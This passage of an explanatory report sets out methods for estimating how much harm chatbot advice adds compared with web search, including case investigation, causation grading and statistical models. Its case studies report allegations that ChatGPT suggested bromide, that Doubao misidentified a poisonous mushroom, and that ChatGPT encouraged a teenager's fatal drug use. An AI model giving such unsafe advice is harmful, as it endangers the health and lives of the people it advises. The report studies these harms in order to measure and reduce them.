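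Countries that got the summaries earlier are also an imperfect baseline for France, because people in those countries may still be getting used to them. If Swiss users were learning to ignore unnecessary warnings in 2026, calls in Switzerland would fall, and the comparison would overstate the increase in France.

### Outages

Researchers can learn little about chatbots from launches of search summaries, and chatbots themselves reached most countries at about the same time. Researchers can learn more from outages, by comparing injuries during the few hours when a popular assistant is down with injuries at the same time and day of the week when it is working. During an outage, the assistant's users have to search, read the label, guess or wait.

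An outage is only useful if it doesn't coincide with anything else that affects accidents. A power cut wouldn't work, for example, because it takes the chatbot offline but also spoils refrigerated food, which can cause food poisoning. Researchers must also know what people used instead. If most of them switched to another chatbot, researchers would only be comparing two chatbots.

A single outage is too short to reveal much. US poison centres receive about 186 reports of accidental exposures an hour, or about 740 in a four-hour outage. If the assistant adds 2% to the total, an outage would reduce that count by about 15, but the count typically varies by 27 in either direction by chance. Even with an unlimited number of ordinary hours for comparison, researchers would need more than 100 hours of outages to detect the effect. They would also need to look at hospital visits, because reports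 to poison centres could fall during an outage just because the assistant isn't there to advise people to call.

### Comparing injured people with themselves

A case-crossover study compares each injured person with themselves at another time. Researchers have used this design to study whether phone calls contribute to car crashes. To study chatbots, they would check whether each person used one in the hour before the accident, and whether they used one in a similar hour when no accident happened. This comparison largely cancels out the effects of lasting traits such as carelessness, age and income.

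Only people who used the assistant on one occasion but not the other affect the estimate, as in the paired test for audits. If 60 people used the assistant only before the accident and 30 used it only on the other occasion, the odds ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.1.

The assistant did not necessarily double the risk, because people ask about turkey when they have one they suspect is unsafe. Questions and accidents will therefore occur together even if every answer is perfect. To account for this, the comparison hour must be one when the same person faced a similar hazard, such as another evening with doubtful leftovers. Researchers must also assume that any effect of the advice is brief and that the person's use of chatbots did not change between the two occasions. Because chatbot use is growing, the comparison occasions should come from both before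 and after the accident, provided that the injury did not change the person's habits.

Memory is a poor source for this, because someone who has been ill for two days will remember what they read beforehand much better than what they read before an uneventful dinner. With consent, researchers could instead use the person's chat and browser histories, which would also let them run the same calculation for web search. If people were twice as likely to have asked the assistant before an accident, and twice as likely to have searched the web, the hazard probably explains both figures. If the odds ratio were 2 for the assistant and 1.2 for search among people facing similar hazards, researchers would have reason to examine the assistant's advice more closely.

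## Deciding whether a chatbot caused a particular injury

Doctors, journalists and judges usually start with one person who was injured after consulting a chatbot, and they want to know whether that person would have avoided the injury by using a search engine instead. A careful investigation cannot settle this for certain, but it can show that one answer is much more likely than the other.

### An order of inquiry

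Some evidence disappears quickly because people delete chats, companies retire models and search results change. An investigator should save the conversation and the search results as soon as possible, then work through seven steps.

1. Establish the injury. Medical records should show what was wrong and which act caused it. Someone who fell ill after eating old turkey may have caught a virus from another guest.
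2. Obtain the whole conversation. A screenshot can leave out a warning two lines further down, or an earlier message in which the person gave the wrong facts. An export of the account is better, and should include anything the assistant remembered from earlier chats.
3. Date the model. One product name can cover many versions, and two of them may answer the same question differently.
4. Check that the advice came before the act. People often consult a chatbot because they have already eaten something and are worried. Timestamps, receipts and photographs are more reliable than memory.
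5. Replay the question many times, using the same version and the same earlier messages.
6. Put the question to the comparison source. For web search, this means the results as they were on the day, which may require archived pages.
7. Ask what else the person knew. They may have read the label, ignored a relative's warning or made up their mind before asking.

In the fifth step, if 12 of 50 replays produce the unsafe advice, the true rate is probably between 14% and 37%, and the injured person's account is believable. If none do, the rate could still be as high as 6%. Even an answer that appears once in 1,000 conversations will reach about 1,000 people if a million ask. People who got hurt are more likely than others to have received one of these rare answers, so a few safe replays are weak evidence that the assistant gave the injured person safe advice.

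### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case. A 60-year-old man arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate (Dolan, *His psychosis was a mystery*, 2025). He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when people took bromide as a sedative. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he had worried about the harms of table salt, asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, and then replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months.

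The injury is well established, although the diagnosis took some work. The man at first said he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed too much chloride, according to the case notes in El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which is odd for someone who had given up salt. This was probably because standard tests can mistake bromide for chloride. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes his chloride as low, which may refer to the true level, and adds that the results suggested bromism only once the doctors knew what he had been taking.

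The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a statement that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

This makes the man's story credible, but it does not show that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide, although some news reports imply that it did. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and Eichenberger and colleagues thought the answer he read probably concerned a use such as cleaning. If so, he may have wrongly applied a true statement to his diet, and the chatbot's fault was failing to ask what he wanted the substitute for.

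Testing today's chatbots cannot show what he read. A newer model might warn against bromide because its developer has improved it, or because its training data include articles about his case. Those articles have also changed what a search engine finds, so an investigator comparing the chatbot with web search should use pages from before August 2025.

The man had studied nutrition at college and had already decided to give up chloride, so at most the chatbot led him to choose bromide. With a search engine, he might have found a cooking site that recommended herbs, or a chemistry page that listed bromide. He bought the bromide online, and the seller's page or the label may have given him another chance to learn that it was not food.

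While reporting *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, Live Science asked OpenAI about the case. A spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, which say its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's later article, *Diagnostic dilemma*, reports that the company also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. The terms may matter to a court, but they are evidence about causation only if the man read them.

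### The mushrooms and the warnings

In June 2026, a user of the Chinese assistant Doubao reportedly fell ill after eating mushrooms picked in a residential compound. Yicai's *豆包误判蘑菇导致用户中毒？* (2026) quotes a statement about the conversation from Li Liang, a vice-president of Doubao's owner, Douyin Group. According to Li, Doubao identified the mushrooms from a photograph as shaggy ink caps, an edible species. It also warned that shaggy ink caps are extremely easy to confuse with a highly poisonous species, said that a picture alone could not rule out poisonous lookalikes, and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild.

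This is the company's account, and a few quoted phrases do not show the order in which the reply presented its information. A reader who sees "shaggy ink cap" at the top, followed by several paragraphs, may not reach the warning. An investigator would want the full reply and the user's next message. If the user wrote "so it's fine if I cook them?", the chatbot's answer to that question could matter more than its first reply.

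The injury also needs checking. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the user suffered acute kidney failure. Li's statement does not name the injury, and the warning he quoted said the poisonous lookalike causes severe stomach and bowel symptoms. Hospital records and a leftover mushroom could show which species was responsible. According to Luo (2026), in *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”*, Li also pointed out that mushrooms from a residential compound can carry pesticides, which could also have caused the injury.

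Although the OECD entry blames the user's "blind trust" in the AI, the effect of the AI's reply depends on what the user would otherwise have done, because the reply contained both a wrong identification and a correct warning. The identification could have harmed someone who would have thrown the mushrooms away, while the warning gave someone determined to eat them at least one more reason not to.

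The user's alternatives to the chatbot may also have been bad. In *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, Dong (2026) notes that Chinese websites recommend testing mushrooms with silver needles or garlic, and that experts reject both methods. Wild mushrooms poisoned 12 people in Shenzhen within two weeks in 2026, and one patient at a Yunnan hospital was a senior doctor. If the Doubao user would otherwise have relied on the garlic test, the assistant's warnings were probably the best advice available.

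A separate case that August shows how little a quick replay can prove. A man in Zhuji went into intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown after eating wild mushrooms that an AI had reportedly called non-toxic. He recovered. For Science and Technology Daily's *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026), reporters questioned several leading assistants, and all replied that they could not reliably recognise poisonous mushrooms. The report does not name the assistant the man used, and his photograph may have looked quite different from anything the reporters submitted. Developers also had two months after the Doubao case to make their assistants more cautious.

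### Sam Nelson's overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an accidental drug overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). The claims below about his conversations are allegations by his parents and their lawyers, which no court had tested when they filed the complaint.

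Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, and it initially refused to answer his questions about using drugs safely, according to the summary of the complaint in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. His parents say that GPT-4o, a later model, gave him personalised advice, and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safety measures to keep people using the product. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from their lawyers at Tech Justice Law, describes several months in which ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour. On the day of the overdose, ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of drugs, according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

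Establishing which model Nelson was using, and when, could be especially informative here. If the logs cover the period when ChatGPT refused, they may show whether he dropped the idea after a refusal, searched elsewhere or went ahead without advice. That would be unusually direct evidence of what he would have done without the assistant's help, although he was younger then and his habits may have changed.

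According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the chatbot encouraged Nelson to take a second drug for nausea that the first had caused, and alcohol also contributed to his death. An investigator should therefore work out, for each substance, whether he took it before or after reading advice about it. Earlier conversations matter too. According to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, his parents allege that ChatGPT had told him the first drug was safe.

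Replaying his last question in a new chat would reveal little, because the complaint is about how ChatGPT responded to someone it had advised for months. A proper replay needs the same version of ChatGPT, the same chat history and whatever ChatGPT had stored about him. Probably only OpenAI could recreate these conditions, so the court may have to order the company to do so or appoint an expert with access.

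Web search is the natural comparison. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that Nelson had used ChatGPT as his main search engine for years. When his mother asked whether it was always reliable, he said it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right". That suggests he would have looked things up without it, and that he rarely checked what it told him. His mother's question also shows that he had heard at least one doubt about its reliability.

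Nelson's death counts as an accident, but an analyst should report it separately from mistakes about mushrooms or salt, like other recreational overdoses.

### Grading the evidence

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many sort suspected drug reactions into six grades using the WHO-UMC system, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. These grades can be adapted to chatbots.

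| Grade | What it would mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Certain | A saved conversation contains the unsafe advice, the person followed it, and nothing else plausibly explains the act |
| Probable | The advice came first, and other explanations are unlikely |
| Possible | The advice came first, but the person could well have done the same anyway |
| Unlikely | The advice came after the act, or something else explains the act better |
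| Conditional | Important evidence is missing but may still turn up |
| Unassessable | Important evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can recover it |

Another common method is the scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. It has ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points, and an unknown answer scores zero. A reaction that scores 9 or more in total counts as definite, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and zero or less as doubtful. Six of the questions have a fairly close equivalent for chatbots.

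| Question about a drug | Question about a chatbot | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have there been conclusive reports of this reaction before? | Has the same advice injured other people? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Did the person read the advice before acting? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | Does the same version repeat the advice when asked again? | +2 | −1 |
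| Could something else have caused the reaction? | Did the person have another reason to act this way? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction also appear with a placebo? | Does the comparison source give the same advice? | −1 | +1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | Does a saved conversation confirm the advice? | +1 | 0 |

The bromide case gets 2 points because the man said he consulted ChatGPT first, and perhaps 2 more for the doctors' test, if he used the version they tried. The other four questions add nothing, so the total is between 2 and 4 out of a possible 9. Naranjo's cut-offs don't apply to the shortened scale, and nobody has tested whether these points predict anything. The total is therefore mainly useful for showing what evidence is missing.

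The third question also means something different when applied to an assistant. Giving a patient a drug again tests both the drug and the patient's response to it. Asking the assistant the same question again is much safer, but it tests only the assistant, so it does not show how the person would respond to the advice.

A more serious problem is that drug scales cover one link between cause and effect, while a chatbot injury involves at least three. The man in Seattle recovered after he stopped taking bromide, which is good evidence that bromide made him ill but no evidence at all that ChatGPT led him to take it. It is better to grade each link separately. On the public evidence, these grades seem reasonable:

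| Link | Bromide | Doubao mushrooms | Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act caused the injury | Certain | Probable | Probable |
| The advice led to the act | Possible | Possible | Conditional |
| The comparison source would have prevented it | Unassessable | Possible | Conditional |

The grades for the Nelson case could rise or fall the most, because a trial may reveal the full chat logs. The bromide case may never become much clearer unless the man still has a record of his conversation.

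### The probability of causation

Statistics from other people can help when the evidence about one person runs out. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 people would be injured with web search and 150 with the assistant. The assistant adds 50 injuries, so if one of the 150 injured users is picked at random, the chance that the assistant made the difference is at least 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. This chance is the probability of causation. Writing R₁ for the risk with the assistant, R₀ for the risk without it and RR for the relative risk R₁ ÷ R₀, the simple formula is

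(R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The formula gives 33% at a relative risk of 1.5 and 50% at a relative risk of 2. The invented figures from the start had relative risks of 1.05 for leftovers and 2 for cleaning products, so the formula gives 5% and 50%. An injured person who had asked about cleaning products would have a much stronger statistical case than one who had asked about leftovers.

The simple formula is only a minimum because it leaves out injuries that the assistant prevented. In Suzuki's terms, the people injured with the assistant are either "causal" or "doomed". The increase in injuries, however, equals the number of causal people minus the number of "preventive" people, whom the assistant protected. The true probability is therefore

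(extra injuries + prevented injuries) ÷ injuries with the assistant

For leftovers, there were 210 illnesses with the assistant and 200 without it. The same two totals are compatible with very different probabilities:

| Illnesses prevented | Illnesses caused | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 110 | 52% |
| 200 | 210 | 100% |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove how far such figures can narrow the answer. They call the quantity the probability of necessity. If the people with and without the assistant are otherwise comparable, it lies between

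1 − 1 ÷ RR (or zero, if that is higher) and (1 − R₀) ÷ R₁ (or 1, if that is lower)

For leftovers, the upper expression is 0.998 ÷ 0.0021, or about 475, so the limit is 1. The limit falls below 1 only when the risks with and without the assistant add up to more than 100%. For example, if 40% of people were injured without the assistant and 80% with it, the probability that the assistant caused a particular injury would lie between 50% and 75%. Accidental injuries are much rarer than that, so in practice the statistics provide a minimum but no useful maximum.

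The minimum is the exact answer only if the assistant never prevents an injury, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This assumption is plausible for asbestos but not for an assistant that often tells people, correctly, to throw the turkey away.

The figures can also mislead if the two groups are not comparable, for example because people turn to a chatbot when their leftovers are especially doubtful. Tian and Pearl show that combining an experiment with records of what people choose for themselves can correct for this, and can sometimes settle whether the chatbot caused the injury.

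They illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it, so the simple formula gives a 12.5% probability of causation. Outside the experiment, two of the 1,000 people who chose to take the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The experiment implies that if nobody had taken the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died. The 28 deaths among people who avoided it account for that whole number, so none of the drug's users would have died without it. The drug must therefore have caused both users' deaths, so the probability of causation is 100%.

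No experiment with chatbots will be large enough to count rare injuries, but researchers could compare rates of unsafe choices instead. If 10% of people make an unsafe choice with web search and 15% do with a chatbot, the chance that the chatbot caused a given unsafe choice by one of its users is at least 33%. Applying that figure to injuries requires assuming that the unsafe choices the chatbot caused are about as dangerous as its users' other unsafe choices.

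*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that facts about the person can raise the minimum. Suppose that half the people who ask about leftovers are experienced chatbot users and half are beginners, and that each group would have 100 illnesses with search. With the assistant, the experienced users have 60 and the beginners 150. The totals are still 200 with search and 210 with the assistant, but the minimum for a beginner who fell ill is now 50 ÷ 150, or 33%, instead of 5%, and the minimum for an experienced user is zero.

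Real cases often involve more than two options and more than two outcomes. The person might have searched the web, asked a forum or guessed, and might have ended up with a stomach ache or in intensive care. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives the narrowest possible limits on the probability of causation in such cases from experimental and observational data. Narrowing those limits further would require more evidence or further assumptions.

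For induced acts, the probability of causation depends mostly on the base rate. Suppose that, of people determined to give up chloride, 1% would end up eating bromide after using a search engine and 5% after using a chatbot. The relative risk is then 5, so the probability of causation is at least 80%. The right comparison group is people already planning such an experiment, not the general public, hardly any of whom would eat bromide whatever they read.

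### The but-for test

Courts in many countries ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's wrongful conduct. In a civil case, the injured person usually has to show a probability above 50% that it would not have. The simple formula exceeds 50% when the relative risk is above 2, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this as a threshold. The threshold is cautious because the true probability can exceed 50% at a lower relative risk. In the second row of the table above, the assistant caused 52% of its users' illnesses even though the relative risk was only 1.05, so a court that required a relative risk above 2 would wrongly reject those claims.

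The legal test and marginal harm also compare the injury with different alternatives. For marginal harm, the alternative is that the person uses a search engine instead of the assistant. The but-for test removes only the wrongful conduct, so the person may still have the same assistant, but with a competent answer. Suppose a user falls ill after an assistant tells her that reheating will make old turkey safe, and the top search results give the same advice. The assistant's marginal harm is zero, because she would have fallen ill anyway. She could still pass the but-for test by showing that a correct answer would have stopped her from eating the turkey.

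Nelson's parents claim that he would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming. Their allegation that OpenAI removed safety measures suggests a specific comparison, with ChatGPT as it would have been had those measures stayed in place. If that version would have refused his questions, the case depends on what he would have done next. If he would have taken the same drugs that day, then the advice, however bad, was not a but-for cause of his death.

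Alcohol does not by itself defeat the parents' claim, because an injury can have several but-for causes. The test requires only that Nelson would have survived without the advice. The test does not work when two causes would each have been sufficient, as in the asbestos example, and some courts then apply a different rule. Passing the test is not enough to win, because a court may also have to decide whether the company owed the user a duty of care, whether it could have foreseen the injury, and how far the user's own carelessness should reduce the compensation.

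A statistic describes a group, so good evidence about the individual should override it. If the turkey's owner had typed "I was about to throw it away, but if you say so", that message would be stronger evidence of causation than any relative risk.

### What incident databases count

Cases that reach the news often end up in an incident database. The AI Incident Database lists the bromide poisoning as one incident with five reports attached, so counting reports instead of incidents would count the same man five times. The word "reportedly" in the incident's title qualifies the claim that ChatGPT suggested bromide.

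Some entries in the OECD's monitor involve no injury. OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026) records an official warning that relying on AI to identify mushrooms could lead to poisoning, but no poisoning. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, so this entry belongs there, but it should not appear in a count of injured people. Even for incidents, the monitor's standard is only that an AI system "directly or indirectly led" to harm, which is looser than requiring that the harm would not have happened without the system.

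To calculate risk from a count of injuries, an analyst also needs the number of people who asked about the hazard, which companies know but databases don't record. If a database listed 20 chatbot injuries one year and 40 the next, the risk per question might have doubled, but people might equally have asked twice as many questions, or journalists might have reported twice as many of the injuries.

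These databases also leave out injuries that followed an ordinary web search. News outlets report it when a man poisons himself after asking ChatGPT, but they probably wouldn't if he had done so after reading a web page. The databases also omit injuries that chatbots prevented. Without these two counts, a database cannot show even whether marginal harm is positive or negative.

Analysts sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 40 injuries, another has 30, and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. This works only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Both lists draw on the news, so they will tend to contain the same famous cases, and the estimate will be too low.

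Databases are much better for discovering hazards than for measuring them. One documented case of bromide poisoning is enough reason for developers to test for it.

Doctors had the same difficulty with the early web. Crocco, Villasís-Keever and Jadad searched the medical literature for people harmed by what they had read online (*Analysis of Cases of Harm Associated With Use of Health Information on the Internet*, 2002). They found 1,512 abstracts and read 186 papers in full, but only three described harm. One reported two cases of emotional harm, another reported poisoned dogs, and the third described a cancer patient whose liver and kidneys failed after he followed bad information about a medicine.

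Crocco and colleagues offered three explanations for finding so little: the risk might really be low, doctors might not report cases, or the published literature might be biased. They could not tell from their search which explanation was right. If doctors published one in 10,000 such injuries, we would expect 10,000 injuries to produce a single published human case. Doctors often don't know what a patient has read, and a patient may not remember which of a dozen web pages contained the bad advice.

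A similar search for chatbot injuries would probably find more cases today, but that would not show that chatbots are more dangerous than the web was in 2002. Doctors now know to ask about ChatGPT, cases involving AI are easier to publish, and chatbots keep transcripts. For a fairer comparison, the same hospitals would ask every patient with an accidental poisoning what they had consulted, and would investigate web searches as thoroughly as chats.

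## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Audits, experiments, injury records and case investigations each supply only part of an estimate of marginal harm, so an analyst has to combine their results in a model.

### The chain in symbols

Suppose an assistant receives N questions about hazards in a year. The analyst sorts the people who ask into groups according to what they would have done without it, and needs these quantities for each group s:

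- wₛ is the group's share of everyone who asks
- aₛ is the chance of an unsafe act after using the assistant
- bₛ is the chance of an unsafe act with only the comparison source
- h₁ and h₀ are the chances that an unsafe act causes an injury, with and without the assistant

Then

marginal harm = N × Σ wₛ × (aₛ × h₁ − bₛ × h₀)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. To allow for severity, the analyst multiplies h₁ and h₀ by the average severity of the injuries that follow, measured for example in days of illness.

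| Term | What could supply it | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| N, hazard questions | Companies' usage logs | Totals for health, but none for household hazards |
| wₛ, what people would have done | Questions asked right after a chat; logs of what people do after a refusal | Surveys about health in general |
| aₛ and bₛ, unsafe acts | Randomised experiments | Trials on illness, but none on accidents |
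| h₁ and h₀, injury after an unsafe act | Injury records combined with observed behaviour; expert judgement | Rough estimates for some hazards; nothing that separates users of assistants from others |
| Severity | Hospital and poison-centre records | Good data on injuries in general, but not on those that follow advice |

Injury records alone are not enough to estimate h₀, because they omit unsafe acts that caused no harm. If a country has 200,000 illnesses a year from badly stored leftovers, and kitchen studies suggest that people eat such leftovers 20 million times a year, h₀ is about 1%. The number of unsafe acts is usually much less certain than the number of injuries.

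Without a trial, an analyst can approximate aₛ and bₛ by multiplying the chance of an unsafe answer by the chance that people follow it. In the invented audit described earlier, 11% of the assistant's answers were unsafe, against 17% for search. If 48% of people follow the assistant's advice and 63% follow what they find by searching, as in the survey by Yun and Bickmore, the estimates are 5.3% for the assistant and 10.7% for search. The method is crude because Yun and Bickmore surveyed few people and did not ask whether the advice people followed was bad. It also leaves out people who get a good answer and ignore it.

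### How many people ask

The best figures on health questions come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages in January 2026 were about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million did so each day. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), so if one in four still ask about healthcare, about 300 million people now do so each week.

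Polls in the United States show similar results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in June 2026. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *Poll* (2026) found that 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites a Pew survey showing that the share of American adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026.

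None of these figures is N. OpenAI's healthcare total includes nearly two million messages a week about health insurance, which pose no risk of accidental injury, and probably leaves out most questions about wiring and ladders. No company appears to have published a count of questions about leftovers, cleaning products or home repairs.

OpenAI could cheaply estimate the share of ChatGPT messages that concern household hazards. It already uses a language model to sort a million messages a month into 23 categories (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). If one message in 1,000 concerned a household hazard, a month's sample would contain about 1,000 of them, enough to measure the share to within about 6% of its value. Misclassification would probably cause larger errors, so people would need to check some of the labels.

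Messages also have to be converted into hazards, because someone may send six messages about the same hazard. In early 2024, Mendel and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for health questions had done so about 4.7 times in the previous year. If that held for the 34% of American adults in the Pew survey, they would ask roughly 420 million times a year. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, OpenAI estimated that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else. That is about 2 billion a year, without counting questions about their own health. Growth since 2024 explains some of the gap, and long conversations probably explain much of the rest. Until someone counts hazards properly, it is better to state marginal harm per million questions.

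### What they would have done instead

Existing surveys provide only limited evidence about the shares wₛ. Of the 242 people in Mendel's follow-up survey who did not turn to a chatbot first, 72% began with a search engine, 21% contacted a doctor, 3% asked friends and 2% went to an emergency department. The results have no category for people who would have dropped the idea or acted without asking anyone.

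Doctors may be a more important alternative than these first choices suggest. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025, reports that 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had skipped a visit to a provider because of what it told them. The press release estimates that this represents 14 million Americans, which looks too high, because 14% of the 66 million it says have ever used AI for health is only about 9 million. The survey also does not show how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

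In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure is unsuitable for aₛ because it counts only the errors that people noticed, which are the ones they were least likely to act on.

OpenAI defines a search-like query as any request that would traditionally have gone to a search engine. By that definition, ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product managers. But the definition assumes that users would otherwise have gone to a search engine, and nobody asked them whether they would have.

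### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant receives 1,000,000 questions about hazards. Of these, 2% lead to an unsafe act, and 1% of unsafe acts cause an injury:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200 injuries

Without the assistant, 80% of the people would have searched the web, and 3% of them would have done something unsafe. Another 15% would have gone ahead without advice, with a 5% chance of an unsafe act. The remaining 5% would have thrown the turkey away or left the socket alone. The injuries would have been

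1,000,000 × (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0) × 0.01 = 315

so marginal harm is 200 − 315 = −115. The assistant prevents 115 injuries on balance.

Now suppose that 50% would have searched, 10% would have acted without advice and 40% would not have acted. There would then have been 200 injuries without the assistant, so marginal harm is zero, even though neither the assistant nor the search engine has changed. The next table shows where the difference comes from, assuming that the assistant's 2% applies to every group.

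| Without the assistant, they would have | Share | Change in injuries | Share in second version | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| searched the web | 80% | −80 | 50% | −50 |
| acted without advice | 15% | −45 | 10% | −30 |
| not acted | 5% | +10 | 40% | +80 |
| Total | 100% | −115 | 100% | 0 |

For people who would not have acted without the assistant, any unsafe act is induced, so the assistant can only add to their injuries. In the second version, it induces 80 injuries and prevents 80 others. If slightly more than 40% would not have acted, the assistant causes more injuries than it prevents, even though its users are safer than people who search and much safer than people who guess. Neither an audit nor a trial in which everyone prepares a turkey would reveal this.

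The calculation also leaves out a benefit. Most of the people who would have thrown their food away get a correct answer, and some of them safely eat the food instead. Marginal harm includes only injuries, so a developer deciding whether to refuse such questions should consider this benefit separately.

### Induced acts from harmless questions

Some induced acts begin with a question that nobody would classify as being about a hazard. The man who poisoned himself with bromide wanted to remove chloride from his diet. To include such cases, the model needs another term:

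N₂ × d × h₁

Here N₂ is the number of other questions that could lead to a risky idea, and d is the net number of unsafe acts the assistant adds per question, after subtracting those the comparison source would have suggested and those the assistant talked people out of. For simplicity, the term assumes the added acts are as dangerous as the others.

N₂ could be very large. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, ideas, tutoring, and health and fitness, made up 28% of the consumer ChatGPT requests that Rijo analysed for September 2026. Suppose the assistant in the example also receives 50 million such questions. If one in 4,350 leads to an additional unsafe act, the result is about 11,500 more unsafe acts and 115 more injuries, enough to cancel the whole benefit in the first version of the example.

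Nobody has measured d, and a rate of one in 4,350 is too low for any affordable experiment to detect. A company could look for these acts in its logs by having a model flag conversations in which the assistant is the first to mention a risky step, and having experts read a sample of them. That would give an upper limit on how many of the ideas came from the assistant, but the company would still have to find out how many people tried them and what a search engine would have suggested.

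### Replacing single values with ranges

The figure of −115 is less precise than it looks because every input behind it is uncertain. A simple first step is to vary one input at a time. The ranges here are invented too.

| Input | Range | Marginal harm at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts with the assistant | 1% to 3% | −215 to −15 |
| Unsafe acts after searching | 2% to 4% | −35 to −195 |
| Unsafe acts without advice | 3% to 7% | −85 to −145 |
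| Share who would not have acted | 0% to 50% | −132 to +34 |
| Injuries per unsafe act, the same with and without the assistant | 0.2% to 3% | −23 to −345 |

The chance of injury affects the size of the estimate most, but neither it nor N can change the sign, because each multiplies both terms of the subtraction. An analyst who only wants to know whether the assistant reduces or increases injuries therefore needs neither number, as long as unsafe acts are equally dangerous with and without the assistant.

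A simulation shows what happens when several inputs are wrong together, which changing one input at a time misses. It draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates marginal harm, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. In the example, every value in the first four ranges is equally likely, the chance of injury is fixed at 1%, and the ratio of searchers to people acting without advice stays at 16 to 3. Marginal harm then averages about −49, and 90% of the results lie between about −190 and +90. The assistant adds injuries in about 30% of the runs.

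The average moved from −115 to −49 mainly because the first estimate assumed that 5% would not have acted, while the middle of the simulation's range is 25%. If the analyst believes 5% is the most likely value, the simulation should draw values near 5% more often. If the analyst has no idea which value is most likely, the original −115 was too optimistic.

To find which input matters most, the analyst can fix each one in turn at the middle of its range and see how much the spread of the results shrinks. The results' standard deviation is 85 injuries when all four inputs vary.

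| Input fixed | Standard deviation of the results |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Unsafe acts with the assistant | 62 |
| Share who would not have acted | 70 |
| Unsafe acts after searching | 76 |
| Unsafe acts without advice | 84 |

With these ranges, the most useful study is a trial of what people do with the assistant. The second most useful is a survey of what they would have done without it, which would probably cost much less. If the survey narrowed the share who would not have acted without the assistant to between 0% and 10%, the chance that the assistant adds injuries would fall from 30% to about 7%. If it narrowed the share to between 40% and 50%, that chance would rise to about 59%. More research on people who act without advice would hardly help.

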